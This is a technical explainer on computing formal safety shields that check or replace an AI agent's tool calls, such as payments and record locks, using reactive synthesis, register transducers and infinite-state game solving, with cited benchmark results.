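The table applies both shields to one of the paper's examples, assuming the controller always chooses a y of at least 10 and never chooses a y greater than x when x is at least 10.

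| Step | x | Agent's y | State | Winning-region shield | Controller-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | free | keeps 6 | changes it to 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | free | keeps 5 | changes it to 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | free | keeps 13 | keeps 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | owed | keeps 16 | keeps 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | owed | changes it to 10 | changes it to 10 |

Only the last output breaks a rule. At that step, y must exceed 9 because x was 5 at the fourth step, and it must be at most 10 because x is now 10, so the only allowed value is 10. The rules don't require the controller-based shield's other two changes, which result only from its controller's strategy.

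In return, the controller-based shield is faster to compute than a winning region and can be built with well-developed synthesis tools. Computing a winning region may never finish, particularly for rules that go beyond safety.

Both shields replace the agent's values. If a builder prefers to refuse calls, the guarantee covers refusals only if the rules given to the synthesis tool include "no call" as a possible move. For amounts, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues can also make the provider return the permitted value closest to the agent's. A closest value always exists over the integers but may not exist over the real numbers. For example, if the agent proposes 5 and y must exceed 9, every permitted value has a smaller permitted value that is closer to 5.

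### The number of literals

With n literals, there are 2ⁿ choices and 2 to the power 2ⁿ reactions. Rodríguez and Sánchez compared an exhaustive search, which checks every reaction, with a guided search on a synthetic specification with two variables:

| Literals | Reactions | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 3.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 47 minutes | 17 seconds |
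| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | no result | 69 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | no result | 7 minutes |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | no result | 1 hour |

When the solver shows that a reaction is invalid, the guided search looks for a small part of it that is already contradictory, then skips every reaction that contains this part. When a reaction is valid, the search skips every reaction that gives the system the same choices and more, because extra options for the system never help the environment break the rules.

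Groups of literals can be translated separately if no variable appears in more than one group. Rodríguez and Sánchez split a train specification with 36 literals into eight groups. The largest had 12 literals and took almost two hours. For tool calls, tests on amounts and tests on file paths usually fall into separate groups. A single rule that compares an amount with several other arguments can merge groups and make the translation much slower.

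After the translation, an ordinary synthesis tool decided each specification in less than seven seconds. Finding the classes therefore takes most of the computing time.

### Faster translation, stricter shield

The second shortcut does not affect realizability, but it makes the shield stricter. In the example, three choices are open when x is at most 8, but only two of them are open when x is 9. The shortcut therefore drops the class "at most 8", and the shield treats these values as if x were 9, which blocks the third choice.

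The shield remains correct because both remaining choices are possible for every x up to 8, but it loses the third choice, where y is above x but at most 9. If x is 0 and the agent proposes 2 in the state "free", the shield changes the value, for example to −1, even though the rules permit 2. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that real environments regularly make moves that leave the system more options than necessary. Banks don't usually set spending limits to trap their customers, so an agent could often run into these unnecessary changes.

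The most permissive shield needs all the classes as well as the winning region. To check that a list of valid reactions is complete, a solver can test whether every possible x belongs to a reaction on the list. If the list leaves out some x, a weaker test establishes whether the shield is still correct by checking that, for every x, the system can produce all the choices in at least one listed reaction.

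A builder can also choose the strictest version, with the fewest classes and a single controller. It is quicker to compute, and Rodríguez and colleagues suggest intrusive shields for critical tasks where the specification should take priority over the agent's policy. For an agent that makes routine payments, a longer computation may be worthwhile if it avoids many needless refusals.

### Time per decision

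Wu, Wang and colleagues published an earlier method for shields over real numbers in 2019. Rodríguez and colleagues tested their method on the same 13 specifications. Their shield took about 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce a final output, compared with about 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method. Their shield took about the same time over the integers, which the earlier method does not support. When it had to find the permitted value closest to the agent's, the average rose slightly, to about 0.17 milliseconds.

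These tests used specifications from work on cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment) and did not involve language-model agents. For an agent's shield, the number of literals in the policy is likely to matter more than the time per decision.

In both tests, the provider called a solver at every step. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) instead computes a formula for the output in advance. If the rule is y > x, for example, the provider can return x + 1. This formula is called a Skolem function. If y can be anything from 10 to x, one Skolem function could always return 10 and another could return x, the largest permitted value.

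In Rodríguez and colleagues' first experiment, the precomputed provider took 2.9 microseconds and the solver took 169. The partitioner took 28 milliseconds, far longer than either, because it searched through the classes one by one, so speeding up only the provider made little difference to the total time. They say the partitioner would be easy to optimise. On the benchmarks, the precomputed version was 50 to 60 times faster than the solver.

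Predictability may be a better reason to compute the provider in advance. A solver can return different permitted values for the same input, and in the benchmarks about 2% to 15% of its outputs differed from the expected ones. A fixed function always returns the same value for the same input, so incidents are easier to reproduce from a log. This approach also requires a theory in which an algorithm can construct such functions, and the tool in these experiments handles only linear arithmetic.

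The paper also mentions that the translation can use fewer literals by replacing any part of a rule that contains no temporal operator with a single variable, even if that part includes several comparisons. The condition "under /hr/ but outside /hr/public/" can then count as one literal instead of two. Reducing a group from four literals to three cuts the number of reactions from 65,536 to 256.

### Explaining why no shield exists

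If the environment can force a violation whatever the system does, no shield exists. A synthesis tool can report this and may produce an automaton for the environment's strategy, but such automata are often hard to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for a short sequence of environment moves that shows why no shield exists.

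Their running example is a version of the changed rules above, with y < x in place of y ≤ x. With the numbers used here, the explanation is "x is 9, then 10". To find it, the program uses a bounded search like the one for contradictory policies, starting with one step and then adding more. For two steps, the solver checks this formula:

∃x₁, x₂ ∀y₁, y₂ ¬(the rules hold at both steps)

If a rule imposes a duty after the last step, the formula treats it as fulfilled.

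This explanation is unconditional, because the environment's moves do not depend on what the system does. Sometimes the environment has to react to the system, or can win sooner by doing so. Rodríguez and colleagues give an example with four rules:

- If x is below 5, y is above 9 three steps later.
- If x is from 5 to 9, the next y is above 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
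- If x is from 10 to 15, y is below x.
- If x is above 15, y is above x.

The environment can force a violation in four steps by playing 4, 4, 4 and 10, since the last y must then be above 9 and below 10. It can also force one in two steps by playing 7, then 10 if y was negative or 16 otherwise. The conditional explanation is shorter, but the reader must follow two cases, and the paper leaves open which kind of explanation is better.

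Any explanation the program finds proves that no shield exists. Searching only for unconditional explanations can fail even when no shield exists, because the environment may need to react. For safety rules, searching for conditional explanations eventually finds one whenever no shield exists, provided that the solver can answer each query and the program keeps increasing the number of steps.

The program can query the solver directly or first translate the rules into Boolean variables. Unconditional searches over 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds with translation and 11 to 19 seconds without it. Conditional searches over ten steps took between six minutes and an hour and a half with translation, and the direct method failed on 5 of the 16 specifications. The reported translation times of 3 to 7 seconds look too low to use for planning. They include 5 seconds for a train specification with 36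 literals, but the 2024 paper on precomputed providers reports more than two and a half hours of preparation for a specification of the same name and size.

In one case study, a drone had to avoid obstacles in wind. The unconditional explanation showed that the modelled wind was too strong for any manoeuvre to help. The conditional explanation relied on wind that changed direction from one step to the next, which the engineers could rule out as unrealistic. They could use both to revise the model until a shield existed.

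An agent's rules can fail in the same way. Suppose someone adds a third payment rule requiring the agent to pay at least 25 every day. Then no shield exists, because the bank can make the rules impossible to satisfy in a single move by reporting a limit of 10. To make a shield possible, the rule's author can add an exception for days with a low limit or an assumption that the limit never falls below 25.

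## Computing a shield that must remember identifiers

The translation into true-or-false variables cannot handle P6, because an unlock call has to name the same record as an earlier lock call. A shield for P6 must remember that record and look ahead, since the environment may refuse the token. Register transducers are a standard model of strategies that can store identifiers and reuse them. For some classes of rules, an algorithm can always find a suitable transducer or prove that none exists, but for others the problem is undecidable.

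### Register transducers

A register transducer is a register automaton that also produces output. As Exibard and colleagues define it, it has finitely many states and registers, and each step goes as follows:

1. It reads a label and a value from the environment, such as token(5).
2. It checks which registers hold this value.
3. Depending on its state, the label and the result of the check, it copies the value into some of its registers or none.
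4. It outputs a label together with the content of one register, such as lock(5), and moves to its next state.

A transducer has exactly one transition for every possible input, so it always produces an output. It cannot generate new identifiers, because it can output only values it has read and the fixed initial value that fills every register at the start. Khalimov and colleagues use a variant that outputs before it stores, so it cannot output a newly read value until the next step.

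The specification is a register automaton that reads inputs and outputs in turn. A transducer realises the specification if the automaton accepts every trace that the transducer can produce. The synthesis problem is to find such a transducer or report that none exists. In bounded synthesis, the user also limits the transducer to k registers, but not its number of states. The transducer represents the agent and its shield together, as the system did in LTL modulo theories.

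A transducer with one register satisfies the specification "every request is later granted", even for an unlimited number of clients, by storing each client's number and granting the request at once.

### Which specifications an algorithm can handle

The answer depends on how the specification automaton treats its runs and on whether the user limits the transducer's registers. Exibard and colleagues summarise the results as follows, including one that Khalimov and colleagues proved first, for universal specifications with a limit:

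| Specification | At most k registers | Any number of registers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with outputs from registers | in 2EXPTIME, or in EXPTIME if k is at least the specification's own number of registers | EXPTIME-complete |
| Universal | in 2EXPTIME | undecidable |
| Nondeterministic | undecidable, even for k = 1 | undecidable |
| Nondeterministic, without tests on inputs | in 2EXPTIME | open |

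"Outputs from registers" means that the specification requires every output value to equal the content of one of its registers. This excludes rules such as "the first output must differ from the first input". No transducer can satisfy that rule, because the environment's first input can be the value that all the registers initially hold. For deterministic specifications that meet the condition, the transducer never needs more registers than the specification has, so the user doesn't have to set a register limit for the algorithm.

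The specifications in the last row can describe where each output value comes from, but they cannot compare input values. An example is "the system repeats every input except one, which it replaces with an earlier input". Bounded synthesis for this class can be solved by considering only inputs that are all different, because the specification cannot test whether two inputs are equal. Exibard and colleagues conjecture that the open case is decidable.

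### From identifiers to a finite game

With at most k registers, the problem can become a game on a finite graph. The construction replaces all values with operations on registers:

1. The environment's move is a label and a test, which is the set of registers that hold the incoming value. There are 2ᵏ possible tests.
2. The system's move is a label, a set of registers in which to store the incoming value, and one register whose content it outputs.
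3. A play of the game is an endless sequence of such moves, known as an action word. It represents every data word whose values pass the tests.
4. Some action words fit no data at all. If the system has just stored one value in both r₁ and r₂, the next input cannot equal r₁ and differ from r₂. The system wins all such plays, because no real environment can produce them.
5. The system wins any other play if every data word that fits it satisfies the specification.
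6. An algorithm solves the game. A winning strategy responds to tests with register operations, and these responses are the transitions of the transducer.

Exibard and colleagues prove that some transducer with k registers realises the specification exactly when the system has a finite-state winning strategy in this game. The method still uses a finite quotient, again made of patterns of equality instead of fixed classes of values.

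To solve the game, the algorithm needs a finite automaton that recognises the plays the system wins. For a universal specification, it starts with the plays the system loses, where a nondeterministic register automaton can guess a failing run on some data word that fits the play. If the algorithm discards the values and tracks only which registers are equal, a finite automaton can recognise these losing plays, and its complement recognises the winning ones.

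A nondeterministic specification needs a universal automaton to describe its violations, and discarding the data values can then leave a language that no finite automaton recognises. In an example from Exibard and colleagues, n different clients send requests and each later receives at least one grant. Without the clients' identifiers, this becomes n requests followed by at least n grants, and a finite automaton cannot compare two unbounded counts.

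Deterministic specifications whose outputs come from registers are simpler to handle, because their own automaton serves as the game graph once its states also record which registers are equal. For an automaton with 20 states and five registers, there are 52 possible patterns of equality among the registers, so this step produces at most 1,040 states, although a further step that removes redundant copying can add more. The general bound for n original states and r registers is n · 2^(r²) states, which would allow about 671 million here.

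The bound for universal specifications is far worse. It is already about 2^262,144 states when the specification has two states and one register and the transducer has one register. Actual games may be much smaller, but a builder can't tell from the bound whether the computation will finish in practice.

### Why a limit on registers does not always help

For nondeterministic specifications, synthesis is undecidable even with one register. The proof starts from universality, the question of whether an automaton accepts every trace. Let A be any nondeterministic register automaton. The environment sends a finite trace w, then a separator, then further letters, each with a label and a value. The specification accepts two kinds of answer:

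- The system copies every input exactly. This is acceptable only if A accepts w.
- The system copies everything except the labels of the first two letters after the separator, which it swaps.

If the separator never comes, the system has to copy. When A accepts every trace, copying always works and needs one register. Otherwise, the environment can send a trace that A rejects. The system must then reply to the first label with the second, which the environment has not yet sent. Since the environment can choose either of two labels, no transducer can always be right.

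A transducer therefore exists exactly when A accepts every trace. An algorithm for this synthesis problem would decide universality, which Neven and colleagues proved undecidable.

### P6 with one record at a time

Suppose that people send the agent records to edit, and that a new task arrives only after the previous one has ended. For each record, the agent can request a token, lock the record, unlock it or wait. The environment answers a request with a token or a refusal, and a refusal is final. A token for the wrong record counts as a refusal. The specification has three rules:

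- Every call names the record from the latest task.
- The agent can unlock a record only with a token for it.
- Every task ends either with the agent locking and then unlocking the record, or with a refusal while the record is unlocked.

A deterministic automaton with one register, r, can check these rules. It copies the record's number into r when a task arrives, then compares later tokens and calls with that number. Every call must name the number in r, so the specification belongs to the first row of the table. Therefore, if any transducer can satisfy the specification, one with a single register can.

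The game has six positions:

| Position | Record | Token | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | unlocked | not requested | a request leads to "ready" or "done"; a lock leads to "exposed" |
| exposed | locked | not requested | a request leads to "closing" or "lost" |
| ready | unlocked | held | a lock leads to "closing" |
| closing | locked | held | an unlock leads to "done" |
| done | unlocked | used or refused | the next task leads to "new" |
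| lost | locked | refused | no call helps |

The agent can also wait in any position, but waiting forever during a task breaks the third rule. A parity game can express such a rule by giving each position a number. The agent wins a play if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Here "done" has the number 2 and every other position has 1, so the agent wins if it keeps returning to "done" or stays there because no more tasks arrive.

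From "exposed", a request can lead to "lost", and waiting never ends the task, so "exposed" is also a losing position. From "new", a request leads either to "done" or to "ready", where the agent can lock and unlock the record. The agent therefore wins by requesting the token before locking the record. The algorithm finds this rule by solving the game, so nobody has to write it separately.

The resulting transducer could run as follows:

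| Input | Comparison with r | r afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| task(5) | not needed | 5 | request(5) |
| token(5) | equal | 5 | lock(5) |
| no event | not needed | 5 | unlock(5) |
| task(9) | not needed | 9 | request(9) |
| token(5) | different | 9 | wait |

The transducer needs the register in the third row because no input mentions record 5 at that point. In the last row, the environment sends a token for the wrong record, and the transducer leaves record 9 unlocked. The game contains no record numbers, so the same six positions cover every record.

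### When the number of records has no limit

If up to three tasks can be open at once, a deterministic automaton with three registers can describe the rules, and the same method works on a larger game. With no limit on open tasks, the requirement to finish them needs a universal automaton.

For any given k, an algorithm can then decide whether a transducer with k registers exists, but there may be no k for which one does. Suppose the environment sends a new task at every step for a while and then only answers requests for tokens. Each task needs several calls, so a backlog builds up. Once the backlog exceeds k records, the transducer has lost at least one record's number and can never finish that task.

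Trying larger and larger values of k does not settle the question either, because no algorithm can compute in general how many registers are enough. Exibard and colleagues prove this with a specification built from a universal automaton A. The environment sends a list of payees, and the system must then do one of two things:

- It repeats every payee on the list again and again, forever.
- It outputs a trace that A accepts.

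A system with k registers can repeat a list of up to k payees. For longer lists, it has to produce a trace that A accepts. If A accepts some trace with k different values, the system can replace those values with payees from the list, because renaming values does not change whether A accepts a trace. An implementation with finitely many registers therefore exists exactly when A accepts at least one trace, and whether A does so is undecidable for universal register automata.

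A builder can avoid the problem by letting the agent decline a task when the registers are full. The number k then becomes an explicit limit on how many records the agent handles at once.

Another approach, taken in *Synthesis with Identifiers* (Ehlers, Seshia and Kress-Gazit, 2014), gives the transducer unlimited memory. According to Khalimov and colleagues, these transducers can add values to an unbounded queue and later compare new inputs with the values in it. This resembles an ordinary program with a growing table, but synthesis for such transducers is undecidable. The paper's synthesis method is sound but incomplete, so any transducer it finds is correct, but it can miss one that exists.

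P2 needs lookahead when the agent must also pay every invoice it accepts, but no register automaton of these kinds can express P2. To use the methods in this section, the rule's author would first have to limit how many approvals can be valid at once.

### Identifiers and amounts with an order

Some rules require checking which of two values is larger, such as a rule that the agent must serve the request with the lowest number. In *Church Synthesis on Register Automata over Linearly Ordered Data Domains*, Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov (2020) show that the result for such rules depends on whether the values are rational or natural numbers.

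If both sides can choose any natural number, synthesis is undecidable even for deterministic specifications, because the game can force the environment to add exactly 1. When a register holds c, the environment must name a larger number d, and the system wins if it can name a number strictly between c and d. The environment can prevent this only by choosing c + 1. Such challenges let the game simulate a program with two counters. Over the rational numbers, there is always a number in between, so this method fails and the problem remains decidable.

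The problem becomes decidable again for natural numbers if only the environment chooses numbers and the system answers with labels from a finite list. The algorithm takes time exponential in the number of registers. This case also covers transducers that output only stored values, since choosing a register amounts to choosing a label from a finite list.

A small game adapted from the 2020 paper shows how the two kinds of number differ. The environment announces a price limit and then quotes prices. Each price must be above the last and below the limit, or the environment loses. After every quote, the agent replies "continue" or "stop". After "stop", the environment wins if it can name one more valid price, and otherwise the agent wins. The environment also wins if the game never ends. With prices in whole cents, the agent wins by always replying "continue", because the environment eventually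 runs out of valid prices. The environment wins with rational prices because it can always name another one below the limit.

The same difference makes the reduction to a finite game harder for natural numbers. Over the rational numbers, an automaton only has to check that each comparison is consistent with the known order of the registers. Over the natural numbers, a play can pass this check at every step and still be impossible. Suppose the environment fixes a limit, then repeatedly counts up from 0 to some number below it and starts again. Such a play is possible only if the limit is greater than every number reached in infinitely many rounds, and no finite automaton can check that.

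Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov (2022), in *A Generic Solution to Register-bounded Synthesis with an Application to Discrete Orders*, solve this for universal specifications when the transducer has at most k registers. They replace the set of possible plays with a slightly larger one that a finite automaton can recognise. The two sets agree on every play that has a finite beginning followed by a block that repeats forever. This is enough because a finite-state transducer that fails in the approximate game also fails on a play of this form, and that play is possible with real numbers.

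| Comparisons | Deterministic, both sides choose any value | Deterministic, outputs from registers | Universal, at most k registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality only | decidable | EXPTIME-complete | in 2EXPTIME |
| order on rational numbers | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| order on natural numbers | undecidable | decidable | in 2EXPTIME |

The 2022 paper's main example also shows that a transducer may need more registers than a universal specification. An arbiter receives the numbers of processes that want a resource. It must acknowledge each of these processes, or one with a higher number, twice in a row. The specification needs only one register, but the arbiter needs two, one for the highest number so far and one for the number it is acknowledging.

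The general method also works for other kinds of values if an algorithm can encode their comparisons as comparisons of natural numbers. An integer becomes a pair of natural numbers, one for positive values and one for negative. For strings, the method can handle the relation "is a prefix of" by storing the length of the longest common prefix for every pair of strings. Rules can then cover file paths, for example by letting the agent read only files in folders that a user has opened to it. Each folder's path should end with a slash, because /hr is also a prefix of /hr-old/plan.txt.

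The method cannot handle exact differences between numbers. If an automaton can test whether one number is exactly 1 more than another, it can count up n times, count down m times and then test for 0. Such a play is possible only if n = m. No finite automaton can check whether n = m, even for plays that end in a repeating block. P5 therefore needs other methods for its running total.

### Formulas and assumptions about the environment

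People usually find it easier to write formulas than automata, but Exibard and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that no decidable and sufficiently expressive logic for data words has a matching automaton model. Some logics do have a translation in one direction. Constraint LTL, which adds comparisons between values a fixed number of steps apart to LTL, always translates into universal register automata. Bounded synthesis therefore applies to it. Khalimov and colleagues use a logic with quantifiers, in which "every input value later appears as an output" becomes:

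∀d G(input = d → F(output = d))

Their translation works for some formulas only, and they note that no translation can work for all of them.

Other researchers study synthesis directly from first-order formulas on data words. *Parameterized Synthesis for Fragments of First-Order Logic over Data Words* (Bérard, Bollig and colleagues, 2019) considers fragments of the logic, and *Synthesis for prefix first-order logic on data words* (2024) considers another. The logic must be restricted because synthesis is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is already undecidable on data words with three variables. This is because, when a formula concerns only the system's own moves, a strategy exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

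No transducer can realise a specification that accepts no answer to some sequence of inputs, even if that sequence never occurs in practice. With a finite alphabet, the specification's author can add an exception that permits any behaviour once the environment breaks an assumption. Register automata cannot always express this exception. For example, if the author assumes that no record appears in two tasks, the exception is "some record appears in two tasks", which universal register automata cannot express. The author can add the exception if a deterministic register automaton can recognise the assumption.

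The author might instead look for a transducer that only has to handle inputs for which the specification accepts an answer. Exibard and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable for universal specifications, even when the transducer has one register. It is also undecidable whether a deterministic specification accepts some answer to every input sequence.

### From one transducer to a shield

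These theorems give one correct strategy, but a permissive shield needs the full set of safe calls. For P6, the transducer requests a token immediately after each task, but an agent that first reads the record would also be safe. A shield that forced the agent to follow the transducer would replace the agent's decisions with a fixed routine.

For a deterministic specification that contains only safety rules, the algorithm can compute the winning region of the finite game, and a shield could permit every move that stays inside it instead of following a single strategy. This is not enough when the specification also contains duties. In the position "closing", waiting once is harmless, but a shield that always permits waiting lets the agent leave the record locked forever. The shield could issue the unlock itself after ten waits, but it could equally allow eleven. Since any such limit can be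 raised to permit more, this rule has no most permissive shield.

When the specification is universal and the shield has a limited number of registers, which calls are safe also depends on what the shield has stored. Two strategies may store different identifiers and so permit different calls later. Combining them into one shield may take more registers than the limit allows.

A transducer also cannot approve a call whose identifier is in none of its registers, so the shield must read 7 as an input before it can approve lock(7). The builder can treat the agent's proposals as part of the environment, so that the shield reads each proposal, stores its identifier and outputs either the same call or a refusal. Because a shield that refuses everything would satisfy any pure safety rule, the specification must also state which proposals the shield has to let through. For P6, it could require the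 shield to permit a lock whenever the agent holds an unused token for the record. But whoever writes the specification would then have to work out the safe calls in advance, which synthesis was supposed to do.

Work on usable tools is also incomplete. Exibard and colleagues wrote in their paper on data word transducers that, to their knowledge, existing synthesis tools did not handle large alphabets. The 2022 paper leaves practical algorithms to future work and suggests adapting finite-alphabet methods that avoid a computationally demanding conversion to deterministic automata.

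Checking a hand-written shield is much easier than computing one. Khalimov and colleagues explain that if a universal specification has m registers and the transducer has k, any possible violation can be found using only m + k + 1 different values. Three record numbers are therefore enough for the one-record version of P6, and an ordinary tool for finite systems can do the check.

The same shortcut does not work for synthesis. Given only three record numbers, a synthesis tool might produce a strategy that treats record 2 specially, and such a strategy has no meaning for record 4,711. The tool would have to base its transitions only on comparisons with the registers while still controlling the exact values it outputs, and the standard method for synthesis with partial information does not support doing both.

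## Computing a shield that must track totals and other changing numbers

Registers cannot add, so they cannot keep the running total that P5 limits to 2,000. Let s be the total so far, including fees. A payment of m is safe only if the total stays within the limit even after the largest possible fee, which is 20. This means that s + m + 20 must be at most 2,000, or:

m ≤ 1,980 − s

The table compares a shield that uses this formula with an enforcer that ignores the coming fee and checks only that s + m is at most 2,000.

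| s before the call | Proposed payment | Largest safe payment | Enforcer | Shield | Fee | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,980 | allows | allows | 15 | 815 |
| 815 | 1,000 | 1,165 | allows | allows | 20 | 1,835 |
| 1,835 | 145 | 145 | allows | allows | 10 | 1,990 |
| 1,990 | 10 | none | allows | refuses | up to 20 | up to 2,020 if the payment goes through |

After the first payment, P5 would permit a payment of up to 1,165, but P1 caps it at 1,000. At s = 1,990, a payment of 10 brings the total to exactly 2,000, so the enforcer allows it, and any fee above 0 then breaks P5. If the agent can propose another payment before the bank reports the last fee, the shield must also reserve 20 for each unreported fee.

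### Formulas in place of lists of states

An algorithm can derive the same limit by solving a game. Heim and Dimitrova (2023), in *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)*, describe games with finitely many locations and finitely many variables, where each variable may take infinitely many values. A state consists of a location and a value for every variable. The algorithm cannot list the states, so it represents a set of states with one formula per location.

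P5 needs one variable, s, and two locations. In "ready", the agent can pay or wait. A payment adds m to s and leads to "charging", where the bank adds its fee and the game returns to "ready". The algorithm computes the losing states backwards, as in the classical game:

1. At the start, the losing states are those with s > 2,000 in either location.
2. In "charging", the bank wins if some fee takes the total over the limit. The formula is ∃f (0 ≤ f ≤ 20 ∧ s + f > 2,000), which simplifies to s > 1,980.
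3. In "ready", the agent can wait, so no new states are lost and the computation stops.

The agent must therefore enter "charging" with a total of at most 1,980, which gives the limit on m. The simplification in the second step is called quantifier elimination. It replaces a formula containing "there exists f" with an equivalent one that does not mention f. Algorithms can always do this for linear arithmetic.

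If all amounts are whole numbers, P5 can also be written as an ordinary finite game with one state for each total up to 2,000. Unlike that game, the formulas don't grow when the limit rises to two million. They also work when a user sets the limit L at the start of each session. The shield then permits payments up to L − 20 − s, and no finite list of totals covers every possible L.

### When the rounds never end

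The computation for P5 is short because the agent can always wait. Duties are harder. Suppose that the agent takes over a debt of d, which can be any whole number, and must eventually clear it by repaying one unit per step. The algorithm now starts from the goal and adds the states from which the agent can force its way there:

- Start: d is at most 0.
- Round 1: d is at most 1.
- Round 2: d is at most 2.

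The agent can clear any debt, but each round of the algorithm adds only one more value of d, so it never reaches the formula "every d". The algorithm can stop after 40 rounds if the debt is known to start at 40, but it has no such stopping point if the starting value is unknown.

In Heim and Dimitrova's own example, the agent must also make decisions. The environment names an integer i at every step, and the agent must add it to x or subtract it from x until x is at most 42 or the environment names 0. The agent wins by subtracting positive numbers and adding negative ones. The plain computation first finds that the agent wins when x is at most 42, then when x is at most 43, then 44, and it runs forever.

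No algorithm can solve all such games, because they can simulate programs with two unbounded counters, and whether such a program halts is undecidable. The counters become two variables, each instruction becomes a location, and the transitions add 1, subtract 1 or test for 0. Neither player has any choice, and the agent wins exactly when the program halts. Boolean abstraction avoids this problem because its rules never compare numbers from different steps, and register-bounded synthesis avoids it because registers only copy values.

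### Acceleration

Heim and Dimitrova's remedy, acceleration, adds infinitely many states in one step by proving that a loop must end. The proof uses an acceleration lemma, which has three parts. For the debt, they are:

- base: d ≤ 0
- step: d′ < d, where d′ is the debt at the next visit to the same location
- conclusion: true for every d

The lemma means that if the debt starts at any value in the conclusion and falls at every step, it eventually satisfies the base. This holds for whole numbers but not for real numbers, which can fall from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and so on without reaching 0. A lemma for real numbers therefore has to require a minimum decrease.

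Before using the lemma, the algorithm checks that the base lies within the set it has already computed. It also checks that the agent can force the step from every state that satisfies the conclusion but not the base. The second check is a smaller game in which the agent must return to the same location with a lower debt, whatever the environment does. Here the agent can do so by repaying one unit. The algorithm can therefore add every d at once, and the next round changes nothing.

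The second check is essential. If the bank could charge one unit of interest after every repayment, the game would still contain a step that lowers the debt, but the bank could always undo that step. The second check would then fail, and the algorithm would not use the lemma.

Finding a suitable lemma is the difficult part. The original method leaves the lemma's parts as unknowns and uses an SMT solver to fill them in. *Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) presents a tool that can instead derive candidate lemmas from the distance between the current values and the target. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) builds complicated lemmas out of simple ones.

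Suppose the agent has y open invoices and still owes x on the current one. Each instalment lowers x by 1. When x reaches 0, the invoice closes, y falls by 1, and the supplier sets x to any amount for the next invoice. An argument about either number alone fails, because x can jump up and most steps leave y unchanged. The combined lemma requires that at every step either y falls, whatever happens to x, or y stays the same and x falls. The 2026 paper opens with a game that needs such an argument and reports that earlier tools could not solve it.

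### Abstraction refinement

Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2025), in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas*, take a different approach in their tool sweap, which replaces the infinite game with a finite one and corrects it as needed. In the debt game, it works as follows:

1. The program keeps only the results of a few tests, such as "d ≤ 0". After each move, the environment announces the new results, which only have to be possible for that single move.
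2. An ordinary LTL synthesis tool solves this finite game. If the agent wins, it also wins the real game, where the environment has fewer options.
3. If the environment wins, a model checker (a program that searches a system's reachable states for errors) compares its announcements with the actual numbers. If they are always correct, the agent cannot win the real game either.
4. Otherwise, the program adds information that excludes the false announcements and starts again.

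At first, the environment wins the debt game by reporting after every repayment that d is still above 0. For a debt of 3, that report becomes false at the third repayment. The program could add the tests "d ≤ 1", "d ≤ 2" and so on, but if the starting debt is unknown, this leads to the same endless sequence as before.

Azzopardi and colleagues therefore also add facts about progress. With GF for "infinitely often", the fact needed here is:

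GF(d falls) → GF(d rises ∨ d ≤ 0)

With this fact added, the environment can no longer keep the debt above 0 forever while the agent keeps repaying it, so the agent wins. sweap adds such facts at the start. It can also examine a loop in a false strategy, use a separate program to prove that the loop ends, and add that result to the finite game.

Encoding the tests on a number also takes fewer true-or-false variables than there are tests. The tests x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the number line into four intervals, and two variables are enough to identify which interval x is in. This encoding reduces the worst-case complexity of synthesis from doubly to singly exponential in the number of tests.

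Abstraction refinement still uses a finite quotient, but an inexact one. Debts of 5 and 50 are in the same class even though they need different numbers of repayments, and the fact about progress supplies the missing information. The finished controller receives only test results, such as whether s + m is at most 1,980, while the program around it stores the actual value of s. Acceleration works with formulas about the numbers themselves and does not need fixed classes.

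### Temporal Stream Logic

Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues introduced a logic for rules about updates in *Temporal Stream Logic* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2019. Formulas in this logic can contain updates such as [total ← add(total, m)], which stores the result of add in the variable total. Values can have any type. The logic treats functions such as add as unknown, so a synthesized program must satisfy the formula whatever these functions do.

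This works well when a rule concerns only the path that data takes. Suppose every file must pass through a function called redact before the agent sends it. A program that always sends redact(file) satisfies the rule. Synthesis can produce this program without a definition of redact, so the proof doesn't establish that redact removes anything.

P5 depends on what addition does. A shield could test whether add(add(s, m), 20) is within the limit, but if add is unknown, it can't infer from the result that a fee of 15 is also within the limit. The proof needs the fact that a smaller fee gives a smaller total. *Temporal Stream Logic modulo Theories (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner, Heim and Passing, 2021) gives the symbols fixed meanings, such as addition on integers.

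Maderbacher and Bloem apply abstraction refinement to this logic in *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (2021). Their method finds which combinations of tests and updates are impossible, but it cannot prove that a loop like the debt repayment ends.

In this logic, a program can choose only among a finite number of updates, so it cannot choose an arbitrary amount. This is enough for a shield that only allows or refuses calls, because the agent's proposed amount is an input and the shield only chooses whether to add it to the total.

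### What a tool's answer permits

If a tool reports that the rules are realizable, some strategy satisfies them against every environment in the model. The builder can deploy that strategy only if the tool also produces it. Issy's distance-based method found 130 benchmark problems realizable but produced C programs for only 106 of them within the time and memory limits. Instead of a single strategy, a permissive shield needs the winning region, which the backward computation provides for safety rules such as P5.

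"Unrealizable" means that no strategy can satisfy the rules in the model. More computing time will not help, so the builder has to change the rules or the assumptions about the environment. The tool sweap also produces a winning strategy for the environment, which can show what to change, while Issy gives only the verdict. A tool's failure to find a strategy is weaker evidence that none exists. Azzopardi and colleagues note that two earlier tools have such limits, as temos stops if its first approximation has no solution, and Consynth searches only for controllers that fit a user-supplied template.

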